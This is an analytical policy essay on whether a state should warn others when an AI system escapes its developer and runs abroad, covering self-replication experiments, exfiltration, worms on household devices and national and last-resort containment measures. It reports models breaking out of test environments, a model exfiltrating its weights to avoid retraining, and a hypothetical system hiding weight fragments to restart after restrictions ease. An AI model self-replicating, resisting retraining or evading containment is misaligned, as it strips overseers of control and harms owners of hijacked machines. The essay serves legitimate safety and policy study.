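# When a Spreading AI System Makes It Worth a State's While to Warn Other States

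## The choice a government faces

Governments have long had to decide whether to warn other states about dangers that begin at home and cross borders, such as an epidemic or a radioactive leak. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that escapes its developer's control and runs on computers abroad would put a government in a similar position. The government could keep the event secret, which has obvious appeal, or warn other governments, which may be able to help and may find out anyway. Whether a warning benefits the state that gives it depends mostly on whether that state can stop the system alone and how long it could keep the event secret.

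### A hypothetical case

Suppose that a company in state A has trained a large AI model and runs it in its own data centre. Its security staff find copies of the model running in three other countries. In state B, an ally of A, and state C, which has no particular ties to A, the copies run on cloud computers rented under false names. In state D, a rival, they run on hacked machines at a university and a few small firms, whose owners have not noticed. The staff cannot tell whether someone stole the model or it copied itself out, or whether they have found every copy. The company tells A's government the same day. As far as anyone in A can tell, the governments of B, C and D do not know.

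A is the home state, where the system originated, and its government must now decide whether to warn the others. B, C and D are host states because copies of the system run on their territory.

The officials who take the company's call may not immediately understand what they are hearing. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes two tabletop exercises that the institute built around a roughly similar incident. The institute concluded from them that policymakers know far less than AI researchers about what such an event could entail. Two exercises are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that the government in the hypothetical would understand the situation from the start.

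### Weights, copies and control

A trained AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A copy works as well as the original, so the copies in B, C and D would keep running even if A's developer deleted every file it holds.

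Exfiltration means that a model's weights leave their developer's control. People can steal or leak the weights. A model running as an agent, which uses software tools and carries out long tasks with little supervision, might also move its own weights.

A further step is self-replication, in which an AI system installs a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can do this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed each model to break into a server, take its login details, copy a set of weights and the supporting software across, and start the copy running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Four open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves in 0% to 33% of the runs in which they did not refuse. Anthropic's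 Claude Opus 4.6 completed the sequence in 81% of such runs, but it copied another model's weights because it had no access to its own. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, so the figures measure ability under easy conditions. They do not show whether a model would try this without being instructed to.

Three months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers. Both findings can be true, because a system that breaks into a server doesn't have to pass an identity check. Together, they make it easier to imagine the system acquiring the hacked machines in D on its own than the rented ones in B and C, where a human accomplice seems more likely.

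A's government has the same practical problem however the copies got there. As Air and colleagues note, an agent that spreads by itself cannot be contained at any single point, and somebody has to disable every copy. Containment here means stopping the system from running and from copying itself further. The problem comes from spread, meaning copies running in more than one country. A system that only reaches abroad, acting on foreign computers over the internet while running at home, is a smaller problem because its developer can switch it off.

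Loss of control is a narrower idea than any of these. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

The hypothetical case may not meet this definition. If criminals stole the weights and now run the copies for profit, someone other than the developer controls them. If the copies run unattended but the police in B, C and D could unplug them all within a week, regaining control would be fairly easy. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's less demanding definition, control is lost when a system has diverged so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse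 unwanted outcomes. A's developer has arguably already lost control in this sense.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) addresses this variety of definitions with a scale based on a review of 130 works. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but fall short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. On the morning of the discovery, A's case looks like a deviation that could become a bounded loss of control.

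*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) splits the definition from Bengio and colleagues into cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is impossible. Governments need a response plan for the first kind, but only measures taken beforehand could have helped with the second. Asking other states for help therefore makes sense only in the first kind of case, where the help could still work.

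The definitions overlook that how hard it is to regain control depends on who takes part. Three cooperating host states might remove copies that A could never remove from a distance, so A's decision whether to tell them helps determine whether the event becomes a loss of control. Officials who wait for the event to qualify as a loss of control before they warn anyone could help cause one. They face the decision whether to warn as soon as the system has spread.

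### What the government can do

A's government has four options. It can hide the event, telling no other state and dealing with the copies quietly. It can delay, planning to tell others once the facts are clearer. It can tell some governments privately, perhaps only B or all three hosts. Or it can tell everyone.

Delay is hard to classify because, from outside, a government that is waiting for better facts looks exactly like one that is hiding the problem. If D discovers the copies while A is waiting, A will struggle to prove that it meant to speak. A can end its silence at any time but cannot take back a warning, so officials always have a reason to put the decision off by another day, even though the copies may be multiplying in the meantime.

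Disclosure here means that the home state tells at least one other government what happened, privately or publicly.

Some existing rules require a company to report serious incidents to its own authorities, and a few set short deadlines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds six provisions with a specific deadline. These include six hours in two guidelines from India's computer emergency response team, 72 hours in a resolution for the Brazilian judiciary, and a graduated schedule in the EU's AI Act. Enforcement looks weak, since 19 of the 27 reporting provisions in the survey specify no consequence for failing to report a serious incident.

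Many reporting duties also apply only after harm has occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that this is true in most cases under both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most capable AI models. Under SB 53, as they read it, exfiltrated weights count as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage results. A's developer has seen no such harm yet, so under a similar law it might not have had to report to its government. Without a report, the government would have had no decision to make about warning other states.

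Such rules determine what a government hears from its companies, but not what it then tells other governments. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Washington and Beijing intend to open a line for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in the article that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

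A warning between governments also differs from a public announcement. A press statement reaches every government at once, but it also reaches whoever is running the copies, and possibly the system itself if it can read the news. It will probably leave out what an investigator in C needs most, such as the machines' network addresses and how to recognise a copy, so it may not bring much help. A confidential warning can include those details and bring help while staying out of the press, but it can leave most of the world uninformed.

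There are proposals for how governments should warn each other, but little settled practice. Gomez and colleagues propose that weight exfiltration or a developer's loss of control should trigger international coordination immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require states to report even a single case of smallpox. Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, published a proposal for national AI safety institutes to commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold even for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.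 A's officials would therefore have to rely largely on their own judgement.

### The argument for telling early

Warning other states may invite an attack on A by revealing a weakness, damage its prestige, expose what its intelligence services can see, and lose it ground in the AI race. Losing ground matters a good deal if A is a leading AI power, since Chatham House (2026) describes the United States and China as putting national advantage before cooperation. The argument below adds these four harms together, without assuming that the total is small or that it is the same for every form of disclosure. Telling an ally privately presumably does A less harm than a public announcement.

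The argument has six premises:

1. The system has spread abroad.
2. The home state cannot contain it alone.
3. Foreign help would improve containment.
4. That help requires disclosure.
5. Hiding the event may fail.
6. Being found out costs the home state more than having told.

Beyond some point, a government is better off warning other states early, before it has all the facts and while help can still change the outcome.

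Two separate arguments lead from premise 1 to this conclusion. Premises 2 to 4 form the containment route, in which A tells the other states because it needs something from them. Premises 5 and 6 form the exposure route, in which A tells them because they may find out anyway. Exposure means that others learn what happened, and whose system it was, without A telling them.

Either route can fail while the other still holds. If A's engineers could disable every copy from home, premise 2 would be false and A would need no help, but traces of the intrusion would remain on the machines in D, where investigators might one day read them. If the secret could never leak, premise 5 would be false, but the copies would still be running on computers that only the authorities in B, C and D can lawfully seize.

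Premise 3 has a time limit. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, so help that arrives after that point may achieve little. A could get around premise 4 by breaking into the foreign machines and removing the copies without asking, but it would then have to keep the intrusion secret too. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with a system that has entrenched itself around the world will take either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. He then sets the geopolitics aside, so this is an assumption of his framework and not a result.

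Once the event becomes known, A loses prestige and suffers the other losses whether or not it told other states. Premise 6 therefore holds only if A suffers an additional loss for having hidden the event. This concealment penalty needs its own evidence.

If all six premises are true, telling benefits A, through either better containment or escape from the penalty, but A may still lose more by telling than it gains. This is why the conclusion includes the words "beyond some point". As copies multiply, foreign help becomes more valuable and somebody is more likely to come across a copy. If A's losses from telling grow more slowly than these benefits, then past some level of spread hiding is worse for A than telling, and a simple inequality can express that level.

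The containment and exposure routes sometimes give a government reason to warn different states. The containment route is a reason to warn the host states, since they can reach the machines, and to give them detailed technical information. The exposure route is a reason to warn any state likely to discover the event and resent the silence, whether or not it hosts a copy. In the hypothetical, A might be tempted to compromise by privately warning only its ally, B. This would help with the copies in B, but the hacked machines in D would keep running and A's rival would be left to discover the intrusion for itself.

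## How an AI system comes to run in several countries

The argument's first premise is that the system has spread abroad, which is easy to get wrong in the first hours. Suppose A's investigators learn only that an AI agent has broken into a university server in D. The agent may have broken in over the internet while its model ran in the company's data centre, or it may have left a working copy of the model on the server. The break-in could look the same to the university in both cases.

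An AI system has spread to D, rather than only reached into it, if a copy there would keep running after the developer switched off every machine the developer controls. Reach can still do lasting damage, since the agent may have stolen data or installed ordinary malicious software that keeps running without it. But A can stop the agent without foreign help, so the containment route gives A no reason to warn other states. The exposure route still applies, because the university may find the break-in and trace it.

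Some systems would combine the two. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The worm installed an AI model on computers with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that large models usually need. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding software, which sent queries to a model on one of the stronger machines. If such a worm had its only GPU machine in C and a thousand small devices in B, the authorities in C could cut all of those devices off from the model. A's most urgent warning would then go to C, even though nearly all the infected machines were in B.

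### The incidents of 2026

The publicly known incidents of 2026 appear to be cases of reach. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic described three such incidents in July and later identified a fourth, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also appears to be a case of reach. Any of these incidents would count as spread if a model were found to have also left a running copy of itself on the systems it entered.

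An incident from April was also a case of reach, though it sounds more like an escape. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Anthropic claimed that a preview version of its Mythos model got out of a restricted test environment, gained internet access and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Air and colleagues note that no weights were transferred and the model did not replicate.

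### Palisade's experiments

The clearest evidence that AI systems can spread comes from a self-replication study that Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published in May 2026. The results vary widely between models.

| Model | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate | Weights installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | Another model's |
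| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | Another model's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | Another model's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | Another model's |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | None |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | Its own |
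| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | Its own |

The rise from 6% to 81% took place within one model family, Anthropic's Claude Opus, in nine months. Leaving out refusals raises some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. Leaving refusals out is reasonable for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training that causes refusals.

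The last column matters more for A. The Decoder explains that the Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights to install. The 81% shows that Opus 4.6 can set up a large model on a machine it has broken into, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic's data centre, as A's model would have had to do if it copied itself out. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but their weights were already public.

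Breaking in was usually easier than making a working copy. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Outside a test, each of the other 34 runs would have been an intrusion into somebody's computer without producing a working copy. A home state whose system tries to spread and mostly fails could therefore still have many intrusions to explain.

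Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the test there, although the copy in India was working and could have attacked further targets.

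This technically met the definition of spread, since copies of one system ran in four countries. But the researchers had rented all four machines, prepared the weaknesses and arranged for each copy to find the next target. It was also a single demonstration. They tested later steps in the chain separately, with a different Qwen model, and 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. A real system could try again after a failure, so low success rates would slow it down but might not stop it.

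### What the critics say

The researchers had planted the weaknesses in their test environments. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that such environments are "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism reports his view that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, other experts worried less about AI systems acting out of control than about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques.

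Air and colleagues concede much of this, and add that the models did not have to work out which machine to attack. A copy also needs a computer with suitable GPUs, and few servers reachable from the internet have them. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a test. The hypothetical case understates this obstacle, because a university in D might well own the right hardware but a small firm probably would not.

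O'Reilly also objects that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. The weights of the largest Qwen model in the study come to about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. Both can be right, since such a transfer would stand out at a small firm in D but not at the cloud companies in B and C. Some of the agents also downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across, which would look like what thousands of legitimate users do, but this is possible only with a published model.

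If the copies' activity is easy to notice, they are less likely to survive for long. But network staff in the host states will be the ones who notice it, which is a problem for a government hoping to keep quiet about the copies.

### Other tests, before and since

The UK's AI Security Institute wants to detect the ability to self-replicate early because its effects may be especially hard to reverse. Its RepliBench evaluations, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, divide replication into four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a copy on a computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models succeeded at many of its components and were improving quickly.

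Success in the institute's replication evaluations rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues, who add that AISI reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate. RepliBench scores the components separately, but a system outside the laboratory would have to complete all of them in order while people tried to stop it, so the 60% is not the chance that a model would succeed in real conditions. If four independent steps each succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed only 13% of the time.

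The worm that Guan and colleagues built in June 2026 addresses some of the complaints about easy targets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux and Windows computers and small household-type devices. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. The researchers had again planted the weaknesses, but they chose ones common in real company networks and left the worm to find them. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would last against alert defenders.

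In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a system could do without GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Their evidence is partial. A small model set itself up on 8 of 9 types of hardware, and a somewhat larger one ran across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. In the most complete test, described in the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a closed network in four of five trials.

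Those eight machines were cloud computers imitating Android devices, and they accepted connections without a login. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying stayed on a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the model that did the planning, so even this test was partly a case of reach. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. His description of what happened seems fair, and Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Their forecast depends on small models reaching GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, which they call a rough estimate.

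A system of this kind would be slow and weak. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days, whereas each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf, a known collection of hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies with the combined power of at most 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Those copies could be in homes in dozens of countries. Because a weak system could run almost anywhere, it would give a home state far more governments to consider warning than a capable one, which needs scarce hardware and leaves conspicuous traffic.

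### Three starting points

In the hypothetical case, the system may have copied itself or been stolen. A third possibility is that the developer published the weights for anyone to download. How the system began to spread affects what A knows that other governments do not.

If the system copied itself out, perhaps only the developer and A's government know about it. A can tell other states that the event took place, whose system it was, what the model can do and how to recognise a copy. The developer's records may also show where the weights went. Other states would learn the most from a warning in this case, but this starting point also has the least evidence behind it, since Palisade's models were following instructions. Air and colleagues cite an earlier controlled experiment with a very specific trigger: Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain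 it to comply with harmful requests, and it then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a control condition.

If people stole the weights, somebody abroad already knows. The thief could be working for a foreign government, perhaps D's. In that case, a warning to D would reveal little except that A had noticed the theft, which the thief would want to know. B and C would still know nothing of the theft until they were warned. Theft also removes some of the obstacles that the critics point to, because a thief may already own suitable computers or can rent them, and needs to move the weights out only once. The number of copies that follow depends on the thief's aims, and a thief who wants to use the model quietly may run very few.

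Anyone can download the weights of an openly published model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.51 terabytes. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) points out that attackers can download the model and run it on their own machines. Investigators in a host state can study the same files without asking anyone, but they can't learn from them who launched the system, what instructions it carries or where it has gone.

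It is also unclear which state is the home state of a published model. In Palisade's four-country run, the Chinese company Alibaba had developed the model, a group based in the United States launched it, and the first machine was in Canada. If the system had escaped the experiment, China would have had almost nothing to disclose, although the developer was Chinese. The people who launched the system would have had the useful facts, as would whichever government they told first. For published models, it therefore makes more sense to treat the state where somebody launched the system as the home state.

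Guan and colleagues were in a similar position on a small scale. Their worm ran on a public model, but they had written the software around it, so they still had information worth sharing privately. They told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing, kept parts of the software out of the paper, and invited other governments to contact them.

These starting points can also combine. Palisade had Claude install Qwen only as a stand-in, but an agent outside a test could do the same because it couldn't reach its own weights. If its developer switched the agent off, the Qwen copies would keep running. Investigators in D would find a Chinese model on the university's server and might reasonably suspect somebody in China. Officials in A would know that an agent developed there had installed the model, which is the one fact that could stop D from blaming the wrong country.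 But they might tell themselves that they had nothing to report, because no weights had left the developer.

### What has happened outside tests

As of October 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI system copying itself onto other people's computers and continuing to run there. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. However, AI systems have reached real systems several times during tests that were supposed to stay closed.

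The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most dangers, because if a government had successfully hidden a case, the public record would look the same as it does now. Developers can also miss their own incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' test runs before its July announcement but missed the January break-in, which it found only after identifying more transcripts in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million. All of these transcripts were in Anthropic's own records, but a developer would receive none from a copy running on someone else's computer.

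## When one state cannot contain it alone

The developer in state A cannot see what its stray copies are doing, but A's government can still try to shut them down. Under Premise 2, the government cannot shut them all down alone. Whether that is true depends on how fast the copies multiply and how far A's power extends into other countries.

### Why partial removal tends to fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies are running and each makes one more copy a day. State A removes the 600 it can reach. The other 400 keep doubling and grow back to 1,000 in about 1.3 days. If State A removes 990 instead, the remaining ten take about 6.6 days to grow back to 1,000.

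The system takes log₂(1/s) doubling times to recover, where s is the share of copies that survive. A therefore gains only about 3.3 more doubling times by leaving a tenth as many survivors.

| Removed | Left | Back to 1,000, doubling hourly | Doubling daily | Doubling every five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 1.3 hours | 1.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 900 | 100 | 3.3 hours | 3.3 days | 17 days |
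| 990 | 10 | 6.6 hours | 6.6 days | 33 days |
| 999 | 1 | 10 hours | 10 days | 50 days |

Hourly doubling is roughly the pace of Palisade's tests, while Zhou and Freeman's forecast for household devices is closer to the slower columns.

Repeating the removal would not let A eliminate every copy, because the border protects the same copies every day. Once A has removed the 600 within its reach, the next day's search can find only new arrivals, while the 400 abroad continue to multiply. Repetition would work if investigators missed copies at random, so that each day's search removed 60% of all copies, wherever they were. Even if the copies doubled daily, the total would then fall by a fifth each day, and the last copy would disappear in about a month.

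A's efforts at home can still slow the spread. Suppose that 60% of new copies land on machines within A's reach and that A removes these at once. Each surviving copy then adds 0.4 copies a day, and the total doubles about every two days instead of every day. If A could reach 99% of the machines where new copies land, the total would take about ten weeks to double.

At that pace, ordinary losses start to matter. Owners reinstall their machines or notice something odd, and rented accounts run out of money. If 2% of the copies disappeared each day for such reasons, the total would shrink by 1% a day, even if no host government knew why. A can therefore succeed alone if the copies beyond its reach disappear faster than they replace themselves there. With 60% reach and daily copying, ordinary losses would have to exceed 40% a day, which is hard to believe.

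### When the copies run short of something

The system cannot keep doubling daily for long, because it will run out of suitable machines. If it can find only 1,000 in the world, and A cleans and secures 600 of them, the remaining 400 copies have nowhere to spread, so the removal lasts. Such a limit is plausible for a large model, because suitable processors are scarce. But 400 copies would still be running abroad, so A would have stopped the growth without containing the system.

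The copies may also depend on something that A controls. The machines in B and C are rented, and if one account in A pays for all of them, A could shut them down together by freezing that account. A server in A that runs the planning for all the copies would be an equally good target. However, the hacked machines in D need no payments, and a system or thief that expects a freeze can open a second account.

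### Means of acting abroad in silence

A's best chance of acting alone is probably through cloud companies based in A. If one of them owns the machines in B and C, it can close the accounts the AI system is using. The company may not need an order to do this, because renting under a false name usually breaches a provider's terms of service.

The United States has used export-control law to issue a compulsory order to an AI company, and the order had worldwide effect. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). According to Cyber Security News (2026), the government was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US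 lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic added more safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives 30 June as the date the order ended.

The letter that lifted the restrictions mentions "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". The last term covers a handover within a single foreign country, so the United States asserts authority over some transactions that take place entirely abroad. But a licence requirement does not stop a copy that is already running on a hacked machine. The order worked because Anthropic hosted the models and could switch them off.

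The order was also impossible to hide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced it on the day it took effect, although the government had not published it. Closing a few fraudulent accounts would attract much less attention, since only whoever was running the copies would lose service.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a proposed bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a more specific power to order a large AI company to restrict or shut down its system. The Secretary could do so if, for example, a system had gained access to its own weights without authorisation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous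 AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed a similar power that month for California, which currently has none.

The federal bill would do little about stray copies. Its orders would go to companies that operate a model and sell access to it, which leaves out a university with a hacked server and probably a cloud company that unknowingly rents machines to a thief. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no direct access to developers' servers. A company that received an order would have to notify its users where practicable, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress, so an order would be hard to keep secret. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and one copy that doubled daily could become about 33,000 in that time.

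Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately. The text of the bill supports him on copies that have already left the developer.

Orders to cloud companies also raise a sovereignty problem. A data centre in C is subject to C's laws, whoever owns it, and C may object to a foreign government directing what happens there. American prosecutors and Microsoft fought for years over emails stored in Ireland, until the CLOUD Act of 2018 required American providers to hand over data wherever they keep it. But the Act gives no general power to switch off customers' machines abroad.

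**Payments and domain names.** A government can use sanctions law to freeze accounts at its own banks, or a court order to seize an internet domain that a company on its territory administers. In 2012 American authorities were able to seize bodog.com, a gambling site registered through a Canadian company, because the firm that runs the .com registry is in Virginia. The sovereignty problem is milder here because officials act only on companies at home, though the effects reach abroad. But sanctions lists and seizure notices are normally public. Freezing payments may stop the rented copies in B and C, but a copy can do without a domain name by using numerical internet addresses.

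**Remote clean-up.** In 2019 the French gendarmerie took over a server in France that controlled a computer worm called Retadup. When infected computers contacted the server, it sent a command that made the worm delete itself, which removed it from more than 850,000 machines. French legal authority covered the server, but the deletions happened on other states' territory, mostly in Latin America. The FBI had a clearer legal basis in 2021, when it removed malicious code from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers under an American warrant, because all of those servers were in the United States.

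The French method works only if the copies take instructions from somewhere. A copy with its own weights may never contact A. To delete it, A's officials would have to break into the server it runs on, and an American or French warrant gives them no authority over a server in D. A clean-up could also destroy records that the university needs to work out what happened.

A's intelligence service could secretly enter the machines in D. Domestic law often permits this, though in the United States a covert action requires the president's written approval. International law is less settled. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while the French defence ministry held in 2019 that even unauthorised entry into French systems may breach sovereignty.

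Stuxnet shows what such an operation can achieve and how it can go wrong. This malicious program, which outside experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. But it also spread to computers elsewhere, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. A's intelligence service would have to find every machine and avoid discovery on each one, in a country that is probably watching for its spies.

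If D's investigators found the intrusion, they would see A's AI system and A's intelligence service on the same university server, and could easily take the whole event for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, found that working out who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. Covert removal would make it harder for D to work that out correctly.

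### Last-resort measures

More drastic measures exist for a system that threatens catastrophe. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might conceivably carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. None would be proportionate to a few copies in three countries, but they serve as an upper limit on what even a very powerful state could do by itself.

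One option is to shut down the internet. The largest networks constantly announce which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to, and if they all withdrew their announcements at once, almost everything would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these networks, and most are probably based abroad. The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, might be easier to shut down, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers, the top level of the system, have their headquarters in the United States. Even then, other servers would keep working from stored records for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need names at all.

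Cutting physical connections is harder still. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points by one count, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but other routes would remain. All these methods only hinder the system's spread and coordination. People would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet.

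A second measure is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. The building around a data centre might also weaken the pulse, since windowless metal siding cuts the field tenfold. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike.

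The third measure is countermeasure software. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the system's copies and delete them. He considers such tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control.

Other states would notice a nuclear detonation or an internet shutdown. Countermeasure software might be easier to hide, since a small program could in principle delete the AI's copies and then itself without anyone noticing. To work globally, however, it would need to break into machines in many countries, and digital vermin would slow those machines down by design. State A would then have two of its own programs spreading abroad and would have to conceal both.

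Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, because unilateral measures on short notice are risky and probably insufficient. This supports premise 2 for a system that has spread around the world. The support is weaker for a smaller event, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. In the hypothetical, those are the measures that would work, and only the authorities in B, C and D can take them.

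### Gruetzemacher's classes of containment

Gruetzemacher's framework for managing loss of control gives these measures an order. It sorts containment into three classes according to how much infrastructure a government has to disrupt:

- Class 0 disrupts at most one data centre. It includes closer monitoring and isolating a particular system, and a developer can often manage without outside help.
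- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or cutting parts of a network. It also includes a coordinated international response.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power supplies, at the cost of catastrophic harm to the population.

A government should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would cause. Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which the system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones. Officials respond to an adversarial system by escalating step by step and keeping each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. They respond to accidental incidents with automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market.

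Containment in this framework only stops the system from operating freely. Governments must then neutralise it before they lift their restrictions, because one surviving copy is enough to restart the spread, as the regrowth arithmetic shows. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a system hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. No known system has done this, but the example shows why a state acting alone might never be sure that it had neutralised every copy.

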